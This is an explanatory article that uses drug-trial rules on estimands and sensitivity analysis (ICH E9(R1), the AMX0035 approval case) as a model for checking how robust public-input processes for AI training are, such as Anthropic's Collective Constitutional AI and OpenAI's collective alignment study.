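# Drug-trial rules on sensitivity analysis as a model for public input to AI training

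## How does a drug trial work, and how does public input reach an AI model?

A confirmatory drug trial is a large, late-stage experiment that a regulator relies on to decide whether doctors may prescribe a medicine. A collective-input process gathers many people's judgments about how an AI model should behave and turns them into rules, rubrics or training data. The AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI have each run one with about a thousand participants.

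Drug trials and the collection of public input for an AI model follow the same outline. Each takes data from roughly a thousand people, though trials vary widely in size, and leads to a decision that affects far more people who took no part. An analyst has to choose whom to exclude, how to treat incomplete answers, which formula to apply and where to set the threshold for passing. Another equally competent analyst might choose differently and reach a different result, and a reader who sees only the published result can't tell whether that would have happened. Drug regulators have worked on this problem for decades and have written rules for it.

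### A confirmatory trial in outline

The sponsor runs the trial and is usually the company that hopes to sell the drug. The regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, reviews the results and decides whether to approve the drug. Much of trial method exists because the sponsor both gains from a favourable result and sees the data first.

In an invented example, a sponsor enrols 1,000 patients to test a drug that should prevent heart attacks. A computer randomly assigns 500 patients to each of two groups, called arms. Patients in one arm receive the drug. Those in the other, the control arm, receive a placebo (a dummy pill that looks the same), or the existing standard treatment if it would be wrong to give them nothing. Because assignment is random, the arms differ only by chance in age, diet, wealth and other traits, including those nobody measured, so a large difference in outcomes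 is evidence that the drug had an effect. The trial may also be blinded, which means that neither the patients nor their doctors know who has the real pill, so their hopes cannot influence what they report.

The sponsor also names an endpoint, the outcome that will decide whether the trial succeeds. Here it is a heart attack within one year. By the end of the year, 100 of the 500 control patients (20%) have had one, compared with 70 of the 500 patients on the drug (14%).

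The p-value is the probability that chance would produce a gap at least this large if the drug had no effect. In this example it is about 0.01, or one in a hundred. By convention, a result with a p-value below 0.05 is called statistically significant. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the drug is useless. The confidence interval gives a range for the size of the effect. Here the 95% interval runs from about 1.4 to 10.6 percentage points, and intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect in 95 of every 100 repetitions of the trial. Both figures measure only the uncertainty due to chance, because they are calculated with every other decision in the analysis taken as given.

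Missing data show why that matters. Suppose that 40 of the patients on the drug stopped coming to the clinic, and the analyst counted all 40 as free of heart attacks. If 20 of them had actually had one, the total in the drug arm rises from 70 to 90, the gap shrinks to two percentage points and the p-value climbs to about 0.4. The trial changes from a success to a failure, although the drug's effect is the same. The analyst could also have left the 40 out or assumed that they fared like the control patients, and each option has its defenders. Someone who chooses after seeing the results can come to favour the convenient option without being dishonest. ICH E9(R1), the international guideline on the matter, therefore calls for sponsors to settle the main choices beforehand and test how far the result depends on them.

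### Collective Constitutional AI

The first of the two public processes was Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation in San Francisco. Anthropic announced it on 17 October 2023 (*Alignment as Jurisprudence*, 2026). Huang, Siddarth and colleagues published the full account, *Collective Constitutional AI*, in June 2024. It describes what they believed to be the first language model fine-tuned (trained further after its basic training) on principles from the public.

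The process builds on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training a model on a written list of principles, called a constitution. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) summarises the method in two stages. First, the model learns from example responses revised against excerpts of the constitution. Then it learns by trial and reward. The reward depends on how well a response fits the constitution, whereas older methods used the preferences of paid human raters. Whoever writes the constitution therefore shapes the training, and in the 2023 experiment the public supplied the material for the constitution.

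A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the adult population by age, gender, income and geography, but its tools did not allow matching by race. The researchers also screened out people who had no familiarity with generative AI, because a pilot without the screen had produced poor data. Like an eligibility criterion in a drug trial, this screen means the results represent a narrower population than all US adults. Huang and colleagues assumed that the bias would be modest because 58% of Americans had by then heard of or used ChatGPT.

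Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) reproduces the invitation that participants saw: "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" They responded on Polis, an open-source platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. In this version, each participant had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense. The 1,002 participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes each. The paper gives 34 per person, which appears to be the number of votes per statement. After the researchers moderated the list, 275 statements remained.

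Next the researchers sorted the participants by opinion. They placed each participant on a two-dimensional map using principal components analysis, a technique that reduces a large table of votes to the few directions along which people differ most. A clustering method called k-means then divided the participants into two groups of people who had voted similarly. The researchers did not use demographic information anywhere in the analysis, so the groups reflect only how people voted.

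The groups matter because of the formula that decided which statements won. For each statement *s*, Huang and colleagues computed its group-aware consensus, or GAC, by multiplying together the estimated rates of agreement in all the groups:

GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group A, *s*) × P(agree | group B, *s*)

The score ranges from 0, when at least one group has no members who agree, to 1, when everyone in every group agrees. Each group's agreement rate is an estimate because most participants voted on only a fraction of the statements.

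Group-aware consensus multiplies the groups' agreement rates, so strong dissent in a small group can lower a popular statement's rank. The designers wanted this as a guard against the tyranny of the majority. Suppose that group A holds four fifths of the participants and group B the rest, and that 95% of group A but only 40% of group B agree with a statement. It has 84% support overall, so in a plain vote it would beat a second statement with 80% support in each group. Under group-aware consensus, the second statement ranks higher, with a score of 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 against 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. The score also depends on the number of groups. Agreement of 85% in each of two groups gives about 0.72, while 85% in each of three groups gives about 0.61.

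Scores for the 275 statements ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with an average of 0.64 and a median of 0.70. The votes did not determine how many statements to include, so the researchers matched the number of ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution, which they called the Standard constitution. They counted 95 distinct ideas in it, split the public's statements into distinct ideas as well, and worked down the ranking from the top until they had 95. The last statement included scored 0.723, which became the effective cut-off and amounts to roughly 85% agreement in both groups.

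Huang and colleagues give two reasons for this choice. A public constitution of similar length and density was less likely to disrupt a training procedure they did not plan to modify, and it made the two constitutions easier to compare. Both are sensible engineering reasons, but neither concerns how much agreement a rule should have before a model is trained on it. They acknowledge this and list alternatives, including a different threshold, counting principles instead of ideas, and keeping every statement but weighting it in training by its score. Since the median was 0.70, the threshold was only slightly above the middle of the ranking, and a modest shift would have added or removed some statements.

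Three people independently merged the winning statements that overlapped and settled their differences by consensus, so that no idea would count twice because several participants had thought of it. The researchers then reworded each statement as an instruction for the training procedure. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The researchers gave every principle equal weight, however strongly people felt about it, and left the model to settle conflicts between principles.

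Finally, they trained two models, one on the Public constitution and one on the Standard constitution, and kept everything else the same, including the random seeds. The Public model showed less social bias on a standard test and performed about as well as the Standard model on most other tests.

A participant's statement, if it scored well enough in the vote, went into the training text after light editing. The process also involved human decisions at almost every step. Huang and colleagues say that selecting, merging and rewording statements all introduced "researcher degrees of freedom", the statistician's term for choices that an analyst could defensibly have made differently. They published the anonymised votes and the code they used to build the constitution, so anyone can rerun the selection with other settings.

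*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) raises a different objection, that the process offers no formal guarantees and doesn't use social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting. It suggests treating the task as an election with many winners, in which values are the candidates and the winning set is the constitution. A formal guarantee would be worth having because it would prove that a voting rule always has some property, for instance that a large enough minority always gets some of its candidates elected. But it would not show whether the 2023 constitution would have looked much the same with 80 ideas instead of 95, which is the kind of question a drug regulator asks.

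According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, Anthropic's own constitution has since changed from a concise list of principles to a long explanation of why the company's model Claude should behave in certain ways. One-line rules that begin "Choose the response that" would be hard to fit into this 2026 version.

### OpenAI's collective alignment study

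OpenAI's counterpart to a constitution is the Model Spec, its published document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, a February 2025 announcement, mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment*, published that August, reported another exercise with about 1,000 people. These participants lived in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their answers in their native language.

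OpenAI's participants judged model behaviour, whereas Anthropic's had voted on rules. They did not have to read the Model Spec. Each reviewed between five and twenty prompts on matters where reasonable people differ. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later release of the data, reprints one that asked whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. For each prompt, participants ranked four possible responses from best to worst and explained their ranking. They also scored a set of ready-made criteria for a good response and could write their own.

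OpenAI could not directly compare a participant's ranking of four responses with the Model Spec, which is a document of principles. It therefore used the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model instructed to read the Spec and rank the same four responses according to it, and compared the two rankings. When the ranker was GPT-5 Thinking, then a new OpenAI model, participants agreed with it about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

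The study's headline result, 80%, measures how far people agree with one ranking model's reading of the Spec, which may differ from how far they agree with the Spec itself. OpenAI gives the example of the Spec's sentence that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. Readers could interpret that sentence in several ways and so rank the four responses differently. OpenAI adds that the ranking model had earlier training on human preference data, which probably influenced its reading. If so, some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the Spec's wording. OpenAI reported 95% confidence intervals for its figures on separate sections of the Spec. Like the interval in a drug trial, these cover chance variation in the sample, and they would not widen if a different ranking model gave different answers.

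OpenAI then tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposed amendments. In the automated one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec and kept those that brought the ranker's judgments closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes, and a model then checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them. The second method was much slower, but it caught things the automated one missed, such as the value people would place on noticing an indirect hint of suicidal intent. OpenAI also tested two versions of the automated method, one that processed conversations in large batches and one that processed them singly, and found that their proposals overlapped substantially. This comparison is a small but relevant robustness check, though OpenAI gives no figure for the overlap and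 both versions relied on the same ranker.

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing the crowd's preferences against safety policy, product plans already under way, and risks that could not show up in the data, such as a permissive rule enabling mass manipulation. It adopted some changes, deferred others and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news report on the study, says that OpenAI adopted a change on political content for a broad audience but held back on tailored political content and erotica. The company did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

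Even an adopted change does not affect a model immediately. The Spec describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company trains its models towards the document and evaluates them against it. It adds that the text is usually up to three months ahead of the models' behaviour, and that training may lag behind an update. Staff from many parts of the company approve the final wording. Anthropic's experiment used public input directly in training, whereas in OpenAI's study the company used the parts it accepted to revise a document that guides training.

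The longer route gave someone a chance to catch a popular but dangerous rule before it reached a model. But it also makes the influence of the thousand participants harder to trace, because a reader who finds a changed sentence in the Spec cannot easily tell whether the reviewers would have made the change without the participants' input. In both processes, the developer designed the study, analysed the data and decided what to do with the result, filling roles that drug law divides between the sponsor and the regulator.

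### Processes from 2026

For OpenAI's main follow-up, in January 2026, Hitzig and colleagues reused the criteria that participants in the 2025 study had rated or written. They removed unusable criteria with the help of language models, leaving around 15,000 for 986 prompts, and released these as rubrics, which are checklists for scoring a model's responses. One version keeps criteria that contradict each other. For a shorter version, the team aimed for up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that do not conflict. They then tested whether the scores predicted human preferences in a study of 982 people, 685 of them from the original study. The team presents the rubrics primarily as a diagnostic and research tool for audits and controlled training experiments, so the rubrics do not by themselves set the behaviour of any OpenAI product.

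In June 2026 Anthropic published the first results of a much larger effort, the Public Record, which surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI (Anthropic, 2026). Nearly half ranked curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes, and 64% feared job losses. The company says it aims to understand how the public thinks and feels about AI, which makes the Public Record an opinion survey. It would become a collective-input process only if Anthropic turned the answers into rules or training data.

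The year's most direct work on robustness comes from outside the companies. Beltoft and colleagues, at the University of Southern Denmark, propose a constitution for national AI models, with Denmark as their example, that citizens and a deliberative committee would revise repeatedly. Provisions that people still disagree on after discussion would carry the label "contested", with the minority's wording printed beside the majority's. The researchers simulated the process with artificial agents and found that the constitution stayed stable even when half of the citizens acted in bad faith, so long as three quarters of the committee acted in good faith. A mostly honest committee from the start is a large assumption. The simulation also concerns sabotage, whereas a drug regulator usually worries that an honest analyst made one defensible choice where another would have changed the answer.

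Developers have so far committed to very little that would address that worry. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, describes frontier developers as still designing their systems around the views of a handful of employees, through internal and unsettled processes. As of October 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published any requirement that a collective-input process fix its choices in advance, or show how its result changes under other choices, before the result reaches a model. The researchers closest to the work have asked for part of this. In 2024, Huang and colleagues listed sensitivity analyses of their methodological choices as future work, and in 2026, Hitzig and colleagues called such analyses of their own cleaning and condensing an important next step.

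## What does ICH E9(R1) ask of a drug's sponsor?

Drug regulators use "sensitivity analysis" to mean a repeated analysis tied to a question that the sponsor has settled in advance. Researchers often use the term more broadly, for almost any analysis repeated with something changed. The regulators' rules come from ICH E9(R1), and much of that guideline concerns how to settle the question.

The International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals for Human Use (ICH) is a body in which regulators and drug companies agree on common guidelines. Its 1998 E9 guideline covers the statistics of clinical trials in general. ICH adopted E9(R1), an addendum to that guideline, in November 2019. FDA issued the US version, *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials*, in May 2021.

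The US version is nonbinding. The word "should" means a recommendation, and a sponsor may use another approach that satisfies the law. In practice, the sponsor and the regulator use the guideline as an agenda for talks before the trial begins. The sponsor can refuse the regulator's advice, but the same regulator will later judge whether the evidence is good enough.

ICH E9(R1) is mainly about randomised trials, but the FDA also applies its principles to observational studies and to single-arm trials, which have no control group.

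### From the objective to the sensitivity analysis

Suppose a sponsor wants to show that a new painkiller helps people with arthritis. This objective is too vague to analyse, so the sponsor first turns it into an estimand, a precise statement of the effect the trial will estimate. It then picks a main estimator, the method that will compute the answer from the data. The estimator relies on assumptions, so the sponsor finally plans sensitivity analyses to find out how much the answer depends on them.

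In the painkiller trial, the estimand might be the average difference in pain after twelve weeks between patients on the drug and patients on placebo. The estimator might be a regression that adjusts for each patient's pain at the start. If the regression gives a difference of 1.2 points on a ten-point scale, that number is the estimate.

This order helps prevent a common mistake. An analyst may use software that drops every patient who took another painkiller during the trial. The result then describes only patients who took no other painkiller, although nobody decided to study only that group. The FDA warns sponsors not to let data collection or the analysis method determine the estimand in this way.

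If a sponsor defines an attractive estimand but finds no reliable way to estimate it, the FDA expects the sponsor to consider a different estimand or trial design. This process, which the agency describes as iterative, happens before the trial starts.

The sponsor records the primary estimand in the trial protocol. The protocol and the statistical analysis plan also name the main estimator and the sensitivity analyses, in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the main analysis exactly. Changing the estimand during the trial damages the trial's credibility and usually requires a protocol amendment. If something unforeseen happens to patients, the sponsor should explain how its response changes the question the trial answers as well as the calculation.

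### The parts of an estimand

An estimand compares what would happen to the same patients under two treatments. A patient can't spend the same twelve weeks on both the drug and the placebo, so researchers can't observe this comparison directly. Instead, they use random assignment to create two comparable groups.

The sponsor builds the estimand from several parts. It specifies the treatment and the alternative, here the new painkiller and a placebo, each added to the patient's usual care. It specifies the population, such as adults with moderate or severe arthritis of the knee. The variable is what the trial records for each patient, here a pain score from 0 to 10 at week twelve. The population-level summary turns the scores into a single comparison, such as the difference between the two averages. The sponsor could instead compare the proportion of patients in each group whose pain halved,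 which could give a different impression of the same drug.

The remaining part concerns intercurrent events, which happen after treatment starts and change what later measurements mean or whether they exist. For example, a patient may stop taking the drug, switch to another, or die. These events also happen in ordinary medical practice, so the FDA doesn't regard them as flaws in a trial. Preventing them artificially could make the trial less informative about how the drug performs outside it.

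Intercurrent events differ from missing data, but analysts used to treat both as missing values. If a patient stops taking the drug but still comes to the clinic, her pain score exists and the sponsor must decide whether it is relevant. If she leaves the study altogether, the analysis may need a score that was never collected. If she dies, there is no score to collect, and an analyst who fills in a plausible one changes the question to what would have happened if she had lived.

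### Five strategies for rescue medication

Rescue medication is an additional treatment that patients may take when the assigned one isn't controlling their symptoms. Trials often have to allow it for ethical reasons. Suppose a woman in the drug arm of the painkiller trial has a pain score of 8 at the start and 6 at week six. She then begins taking rescue tablets, and at week twelve her score is 3.

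Her data can count in five ways, depending on the strategy that the sponsor has chosen for rescue medication.

| Strategy | Question that the trial answers | How this patient counts |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | How much pain do patients have at week twelve if doctors prescribe the drug and allow rescue tablets? | Her actual score of 3 |
| Hypothetical | How much pain would they have at week twelve if rescue tablets were unavailable? | A predicted score, perhaps 6 |
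| Composite variable | How many patients get relief without rescue tablets? | A failure, whatever her later score |
| While on treatment | How much pain do patients have before they take any rescue tablets? | Her score of 6 at week six |
| Principal stratum | How well does the drug work in people who would need no rescue tablets on either treatment? | Outside the population |

The treatment policy strategy looks the simplest because it uses the scores as they stand. It works well if the trial keeps measuring patients after they take rescue medication. If measurement stops then, the analyst has to make an assumption about the later scores, and the FDA thinks it will often be implausible to assume that these patients fared like the others. The strategy can also make two treatments look more alike than they are, because patients on placebo may take more rescue medication and so end up with similar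 pain. The agency therefore suggests reporting, alongside the main result, how many patients in each arm used additional medication.

Under a hypothetical strategy, the analyst predicts a score that nobody observed. Earlier measurements and the scores of similar patients who took no tablets help, but only under strong assumptions. The sponsor also has to specify the scenario exactly. "If the patient took no rescue medication" could mean that none was available or that she felt well enough to do without it, and her pain would differ greatly between the two. The FDA accepts that the effect of a drug without rescue medication may be worth knowing. It is much more doubtful about asking how patients who stopped because of side effects would have done had they continued, because being unable to tolerate a drug is itself a bad outcome.

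A composite strategy needs no prediction, because taking a rescue tablet becomes part of the outcome. The difficulty is in interpreting the result, since a patient who took one tablet on a bad afternoon and a patient whom the drug didn't help at all would both count as failures. If a trial scores such events numerically, the scores should reflect how badly the patient did, so death might rank below stopping treatment because of side effects.

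The while-on-treatment strategy leaves out the period after the event, which can be misleading if one treatment brings the event on sooner. For example, a drug might give good relief for two weeks, after which patients need rescue tablets. The FDA therefore recommends also publishing the time to the event.

A principal stratum is a group of patients defined by what would happen to them under each treatment. With two treatments there are four strata: people who would need rescue tablets on both, on neither, only on the drug or only on placebo. Each patient gets only one treatment, so the analyst has to infer which stratum each belongs to. The patients who took no tablets on the drug may not be comparable with those who took none on placebo. People who manage without tablets on placebo probably have mild arthritis, whereas those who manage without them on an effective drug include some with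 severe arthritis whom the drug has helped.

One trial can use several strategies. A sponsor might choose treatment policy for rescue tablets and a composite variable for death, since treatment policy needs a later score and a patient who has died has none. None of the five strategies is correct in general. The guideline requires the sponsor to choose one for each important event, in advance and with a reason. Otherwise the woman with arthritis could count as a striking success or a failure, depending on which strategy the sponsor preferred after seeing the results.

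### Sensitivity analysis and supplementary analysis

For each estimand that will matter to approval or the drug's label, the FDA asks the sponsor to write down the assumptions behind the main estimator. The sponsor then prespecifies one or more sensitivity analyses, which target the same estimand and test whether the estimate holds if those assumptions are wrong.

Keeping the estimand fixed makes the comparison informative. Suppose the main analysis of the painkiller trial uses the treatment policy strategy and finds that the drug reduces pain. A second analysis counts every use of rescue tablets as a failure and finds no difference between the arms. Both findings could be right, because patients on the drug might end up in less pain while needing rescue tablets just as often. The second analysis therefore doesn't show that the first result is fragile. A sensitivity analysis would keep the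 original question and change, for instance, what the analyst assumes about patients who stopped attending.

The FDA also advises against altering several aspects of the analysis at once. If an analyst changes both the treatment of missing scores and the shape of the statistical model, and the benefit disappears, nobody can tell which change was responsible. It is better to state each altered assumption and examine its effect separately, then consider whether any combination needs its own analysis. It also helps to separate assumptions that can be checked against the data from those that can't. For example, an analyst can compare an assumed straight-line improvement with the scores at each visit, but can't use the dataset to confirm an assumption about patients who left and never returned.

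An analysis may rest on untestable assumptions, but an estimator that relies on many assumptions, or strong ones, needs more extensive sensitivity analysis. If a sponsor cannot comprehensively investigate the effect of wrong assumptions, the FDA may reject that combination of estimand and method as a basis for decisions. This is perhaps the guideline's most demanding rule. In many fields an author can address an untestable assumption with a sentence on limitations, but a drug sponsor may have to choose a different question or run a different trial.

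The trial report then labels each main, sensitivity and supplementary analysis as prespecified, added while the trial was still blinded, or post hoc, meaning added after the analysts could see the results by arm. The second category is needed because unexpected things happen during trials. Analysts who don't know which patients took the drug can't easily choose an analysis that favours it. Post hoc analyses are still allowed, but readers can see from the label that the analysts could have chosen them for their results.

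A supplementary analysis is any further analysis that helps people understand the treatment effect. The FDA gives it less weight if the agency and the sponsor have agreed on the estimand and the main estimate has held up under sensitivity analysis. The 1998 guideline encouraged sponsors to run a per-protocol analysis, restricted to patients who followed the trial's rules closely, beside the analysis of nearly all patients. Agreement between the two increased confidence in the result. The addendum gives per-protocol analysis a smaller role because patients who follow the rules on the drug may differ from those who follow them on placebo, and the comparison may not correspond to any estimand that people want.

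### A tipping-point analysis

The sponsor can try a few alternative assumptions in a sensitivity analysis and report what happens to the result. In a tipping-point analysis, the sponsor looks for the assumption that would overturn the conclusion. People can then argue about whether that assumption is believable.

In an invented trial, each arm has 100 patients, who either respond to treatment or don't. Ten patients in each arm have no recorded outcome. Of the other 90 in each arm, 50 responded on the drug and 30 on placebo. The table uses a two-proportion z-test, a standard test for comparing two percentages, without the small adjustment called a continuity correction.

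| Assumption about the missing patients | Responders on the drug | Responders on placebo | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 50 of 90 | 30 of 90 | 0.003 |
| None responded in either arm | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.004 |
| None on the drug and 6 on placebo responded | 50 of 100 | 36 of 100 | 0.046 |
| None on the drug and 7 on placebo responded | 50 of 100 | 37 of 100 | 0.064 |
| None on the drug and all 10 on placebo responded | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.16 |

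The harshest assumption about the drug arm is that none of its missing patients responded. Under that assumption, the tipping point comes when seven of the ten missing placebo patients are assumed to have responded, because the result is then no longer statistically significant.

We can judge the tipping point by comparing it with the patients whose outcomes are known. In the placebo arm, one third of those patients responded. At that rate, about three of the ten missing placebo patients would have responded. In the drug arm the rate was 56%, which suggests five or six responders among the missing ten. The trial reaches its tipping point only if the missing placebo patients did more than twice as well as the others in their arm, while the missing drug patients did far worse than the others in theirs. Patients may well stop coming to the clinic because they feel better or because they have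 side effects, but it is hard to think of a reason why the missing patients would do so much better than the others in one arm and so much worse in the other.

Under less pessimistic assumptions about the drug arm, more of the missing placebo patients would have to respond to reach the tipping point, where the p-value rises above 0.05. If one missing drug patient responded, it would take eight missing placebo patients responding. If two responded, it would take nine, and if three responded, it would take all ten. If four or more responded, no outcome among the missing placebo patients could reach the tipping point.

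An analyst would reasonably call this result robust to missing data, but that is a judgment about plausibility rather than proof, because the worst case in the table does overturn the result. The analysis also tests only the assumption about missing data. The calculation would come out the same if the trial had enrolled the wrong patients or if half of them had guessed which pill they were taking. A tipping-point analysis like this one changes only what the analyst assumes about unrecorded outcomes, unlike the fragility index, a related count that changes outcomes the trial recorded.

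### The case of AMX0035

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) is a fatal disease that progressively destroys the nerve cells that control movement. The company Amylyx developed AMX0035, later sold as Relyvrio, to slow it. Its CENTAUR trial assigned 89 patients to the drug and 48 to placebo for 24 weeks. The main outcome was the rate of decline on the ALSFRS-R, a 48-point scale of everyday functions such as breathing and hand movement. Freilich and Massie (2022), in *AMX0035*, told the FDA's outside advisers that Amylyx reported a difference of 2.32 points in favour of the drug (p = 0.034).

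The dispute over how to analyse CENTAUR started long before the results came in. According to Tandon's *AMX0035 Clinical Overview*, the FDA advised Amylyx at a 2016 meeting to use a joint rank analysis. This method ranks patients from worst outcome to best on survival and function together, so that death counts as a bad outcome. In the guideline's terms, it applies a composite strategy to death. The agency repeated the advice in 2019 and asked the company to specify its estimand and how it would handle intercurrent events. Amylyx declined to make the joint rank its primary analysis. It submitted a revised plan in October 2019, but the FDA didn't review it before the company learned the results in November.

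Amylyx's primary analysis assumed that function declines in a straight line. It also treated scores cut off by death as missing at random, which assumes that patients with missing scores would have fared like similar patients whose scores were known. Seven patients died within the 24 weeks, five on the drug and two on placebo. The primary analysis left out two patients on the drug who died before any follow-up visit. Another 23 patients were alive at week 24 but had no score for that week.

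The FDA's reviewers first tested the straight-line assumption. A quadratic model allows a curve, while a mean-per-visit model estimates the average at each visit without assuming any shape. Freilich and Massie presented four such analyses.

| Analysis of the ALSFRS-R | Advantage for the drug at week 24, in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Amylyx's primary straight-line model | 2.32 | 0.034 |
| Quadratic model that Amylyx reported as its backup | 2.28 | 0.0385 |
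| Quadratic model that Amylyx had prespecified | 1.68 | 0.1134 |
| FDA's quadratic model, with a separate bend for each arm | 1.97 | 0.0644 |
| FDA's mean-per-visit model | 1.86 | 0.0749 |

Every estimate favours the drug, but the only alternative with a p-value below 0.05 is the quadratic model that Amylyx substituted for the one in its plan. In the script published with Tandon's, Massie called this substitute unreliable because it was post hoc. The prespecified model gave an effect more than a quarter smaller than the main result. Without a written plan, a reader would have seen one backup analysis that agreed closely with the main one.

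The joint rank results also differed between Amylyx's analysis, which gave a p-value of 0.0381, and the FDA's, which gave 0.0785. For patients with missing scores, Amylyx had carried forward the last score on record, which amounts to assuming that someone with ALS stops getting worse after leaving a trial. The FDA used multiple imputation, which fills each gap many times with plausible values so that the final result reflects some of the uncertainty. It also put back the two patients who had died early. Because the FDA made both changes at once, the two p-values don't show how much each change contributed. The joint rank also wasn't strictly a sensitivity analysis of the primary result, because it made death part of the outcome and so estimated something different, though arguably more useful.

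Re-analysis could not fix some problems. Because of a shipping fault, the first 18 patients all received the drug and the next nine all received placebo. The drug tasted bitter and upset patients' stomachs, so some of them may have realized what they were taking.

On 30 March 2022 the advisers voted six to four that the data did not establish that the drug worked. FDA's *Final Summary Minutes* (2022) list the small sample, the randomisation problem and the treatment of missing data among the reasons.

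Amylyx then submitted new analyses, mainly of survival. After CENTAUR, participants could join an extension in which everyone took the drug. Median survival was 4.8 months longer for patients who had started on the drug than for those who had started on placebo. The company argued that this understated the benefit, because 71% of the placebo patients had switched to the drug in the extension. It offered two analyses to correct for the switching and called them sensitivity analyses. One compared the survival of patients on the drug with predictions from a European database and produced an estimated gain of 9.9 months. The other used a statistical model to estimate how long the placebo patients would have lived without switching, and produced an estimated gain of 9.7 months.

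In a briefing document for the advisers' second meeting, the FDA (2022) objected that both analyses were post hoc. The database comparison was not randomised, and the switching model relied on strong, untestable assumptions. The model also reused the same deaths, so it added no independent evidence. Its larger estimate came with a wider confidence interval and the same p-value as before. The original comparison followed patients as randomised, whether or not they later switched, which the guideline calls a treatment policy strategy. The model estimated survival without switching, which the guideline calls a hypothetical strategy. Because this is a different question, agreement between the two results could not show that the first was robust.

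The second vote, on 7 September, went seven to two in the drug's favour. FDA's *Final Summary Minutes* (2022) for that day record that members disagreed about the new survival analyses. The question had also changed since March, when the advisers had to say whether the data established that the drug was effective. In September they had to say whether the evidence was sufficient to support approval, and they could consider the seriousness of ALS, the need for treatments and a larger trial already under way.

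The FDA approved the drug on 29 September without waiting for that trial, according to Pink Sheet's *Regulatory Flexibility*. The agency relied on CENTAUR and the post hoc survival analysis, although Pink Sheet's *Amylyx's Relyvrio* reports that it conceded CENTAUR was not statistically persuasive. The approval was full, but Citeline's *Amylyx's Relyvrio Could See Fast Sales Growth, But Also Spark Pricing Debate* notes that the label advised caution about the survival result.

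The larger trial, PHOENIX, followed 664 patients for 48 weeks (Alzforum, *Nearly Two Years After FDA Approval, Relyvrio Bombs Phase 3 for ALS*). In March 2024 Amylyx announced that the trial had failed on its main and secondary outcomes (Amylyx, 2024). Patients on the drug lost 14.98 points on the scale and those on placebo lost 15.32 (BioSpace, *Amylyx Sheds More Light on Relyvrio's Late-Stage Trial Failure in ALS*, 2024). The p-value for that difference was 0.667. One of its lead investigators called the trial well powered and well executed (ALS News Today, *AAN 2024*, 2024). Amylyx withdrew the drug from the US and Canadian markets that April (NeurologyLive, *Amylyx Pharmaceuticals Discontinues AMX0035 After Failing Primary End Point*, 2024).

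The reviewers estimated a benefit in every analysis, so they had not shown the drug to be ineffective. But a 2.32-point difference in a trial of 137 people could have arisen by chance under any of the models, and the result cleared the usual threshold only under particular assumptions, at least one of which looked doubtful. That was a good reason to want a second trial. The FDA also had reason to act sooner, because many patients would not have lived to see the second trial finish.

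The FDA described two earlier ALS drug approvals to its advisers, and they show how much such evidence can vary. Edaravone's approval also relied on one trial, which had 137 patients and found a difference of 2.5 points, with a p-value of 0.013. The FDA's alternative analyses strengthened the case, with p-values of 0.0003 and, for the joint rank, 0.0009. Riluzole, approved in 1995, missed significance in both of its trials under the prespecified method. The FDA thought that method was wrong, so it departed from the written plan and accepted the results of another test, which gave a p-value of 0.05 in each trial.

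### What practitioners still find unclear

The Estimands Implementation Working Group, sponsored by European industry and statistical bodies, has spent more than five years helping companies apply the guideline. *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (Fletcher, Wright and colleagues, 2025) sets out the points the group still wants ICH to clarify, preferably in an official set of questions and answers.

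People disagree about some of the basic terms in ICH E9(R1). The guideline tells sponsors to begin from a "clinical question of interest" but never defines the term, and people disagree about whether it means the trial's general purpose or a full description of the estimand in plain language. The definition of an intercurrent event covers only what happens after treatment starts. This leaves out delays in preparing some cancer therapies, which are manufactured after a patient has been assigned to them, even though such delays can affect the outcome. People also disagree about how to classify a laboratory's mishandling of a blood sample. Some treat it as an intercurrent event because no measurement exists. Others call it missing data because the patient still had a blood level that the laboratory could have measured. The second reading better fits the guideline's distinction between intercurrent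 events and missing data.

Sponsors also don't know how many intercurrent events to list. Death matters in almost any disease, yet teams often leave it out when they expect few deaths. Fletcher and colleagues report that there is no consensus on whether to choose events by clinical importance or by expected frequency.

The guideline's definition of the treatment policy strategy is also confusing. It first describes the intercurrent event as irrelevant to the effect, then includes the event in the treatments being compared. If patients take rescue tablets as part of their treatment, the tablets may well have helped cause the outcome, so "irrelevant" is a poor description.

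Practitioners use the term "supplementary analysis" in three ways. Some mean a different estimator aimed at the same estimand. Others mean an analysis that changes part of the estimand, such as the definition of the outcome. A third group means background information that helps to interpret the estimate, such as how many patients in each arm took rescue medication and when. The difference matters because the label determines how much weight an analysis gets. Under the second definition, the joint rank analysis of AMX0035 would be supplementary and would deserve lower priority than the straight-line result, even though the FDA's reviewers considered the joint rank analysis better. The guideline's ranking depends on the regulator and the sponsor having agreed on the primary estimand, which they had not done for AMX0035.

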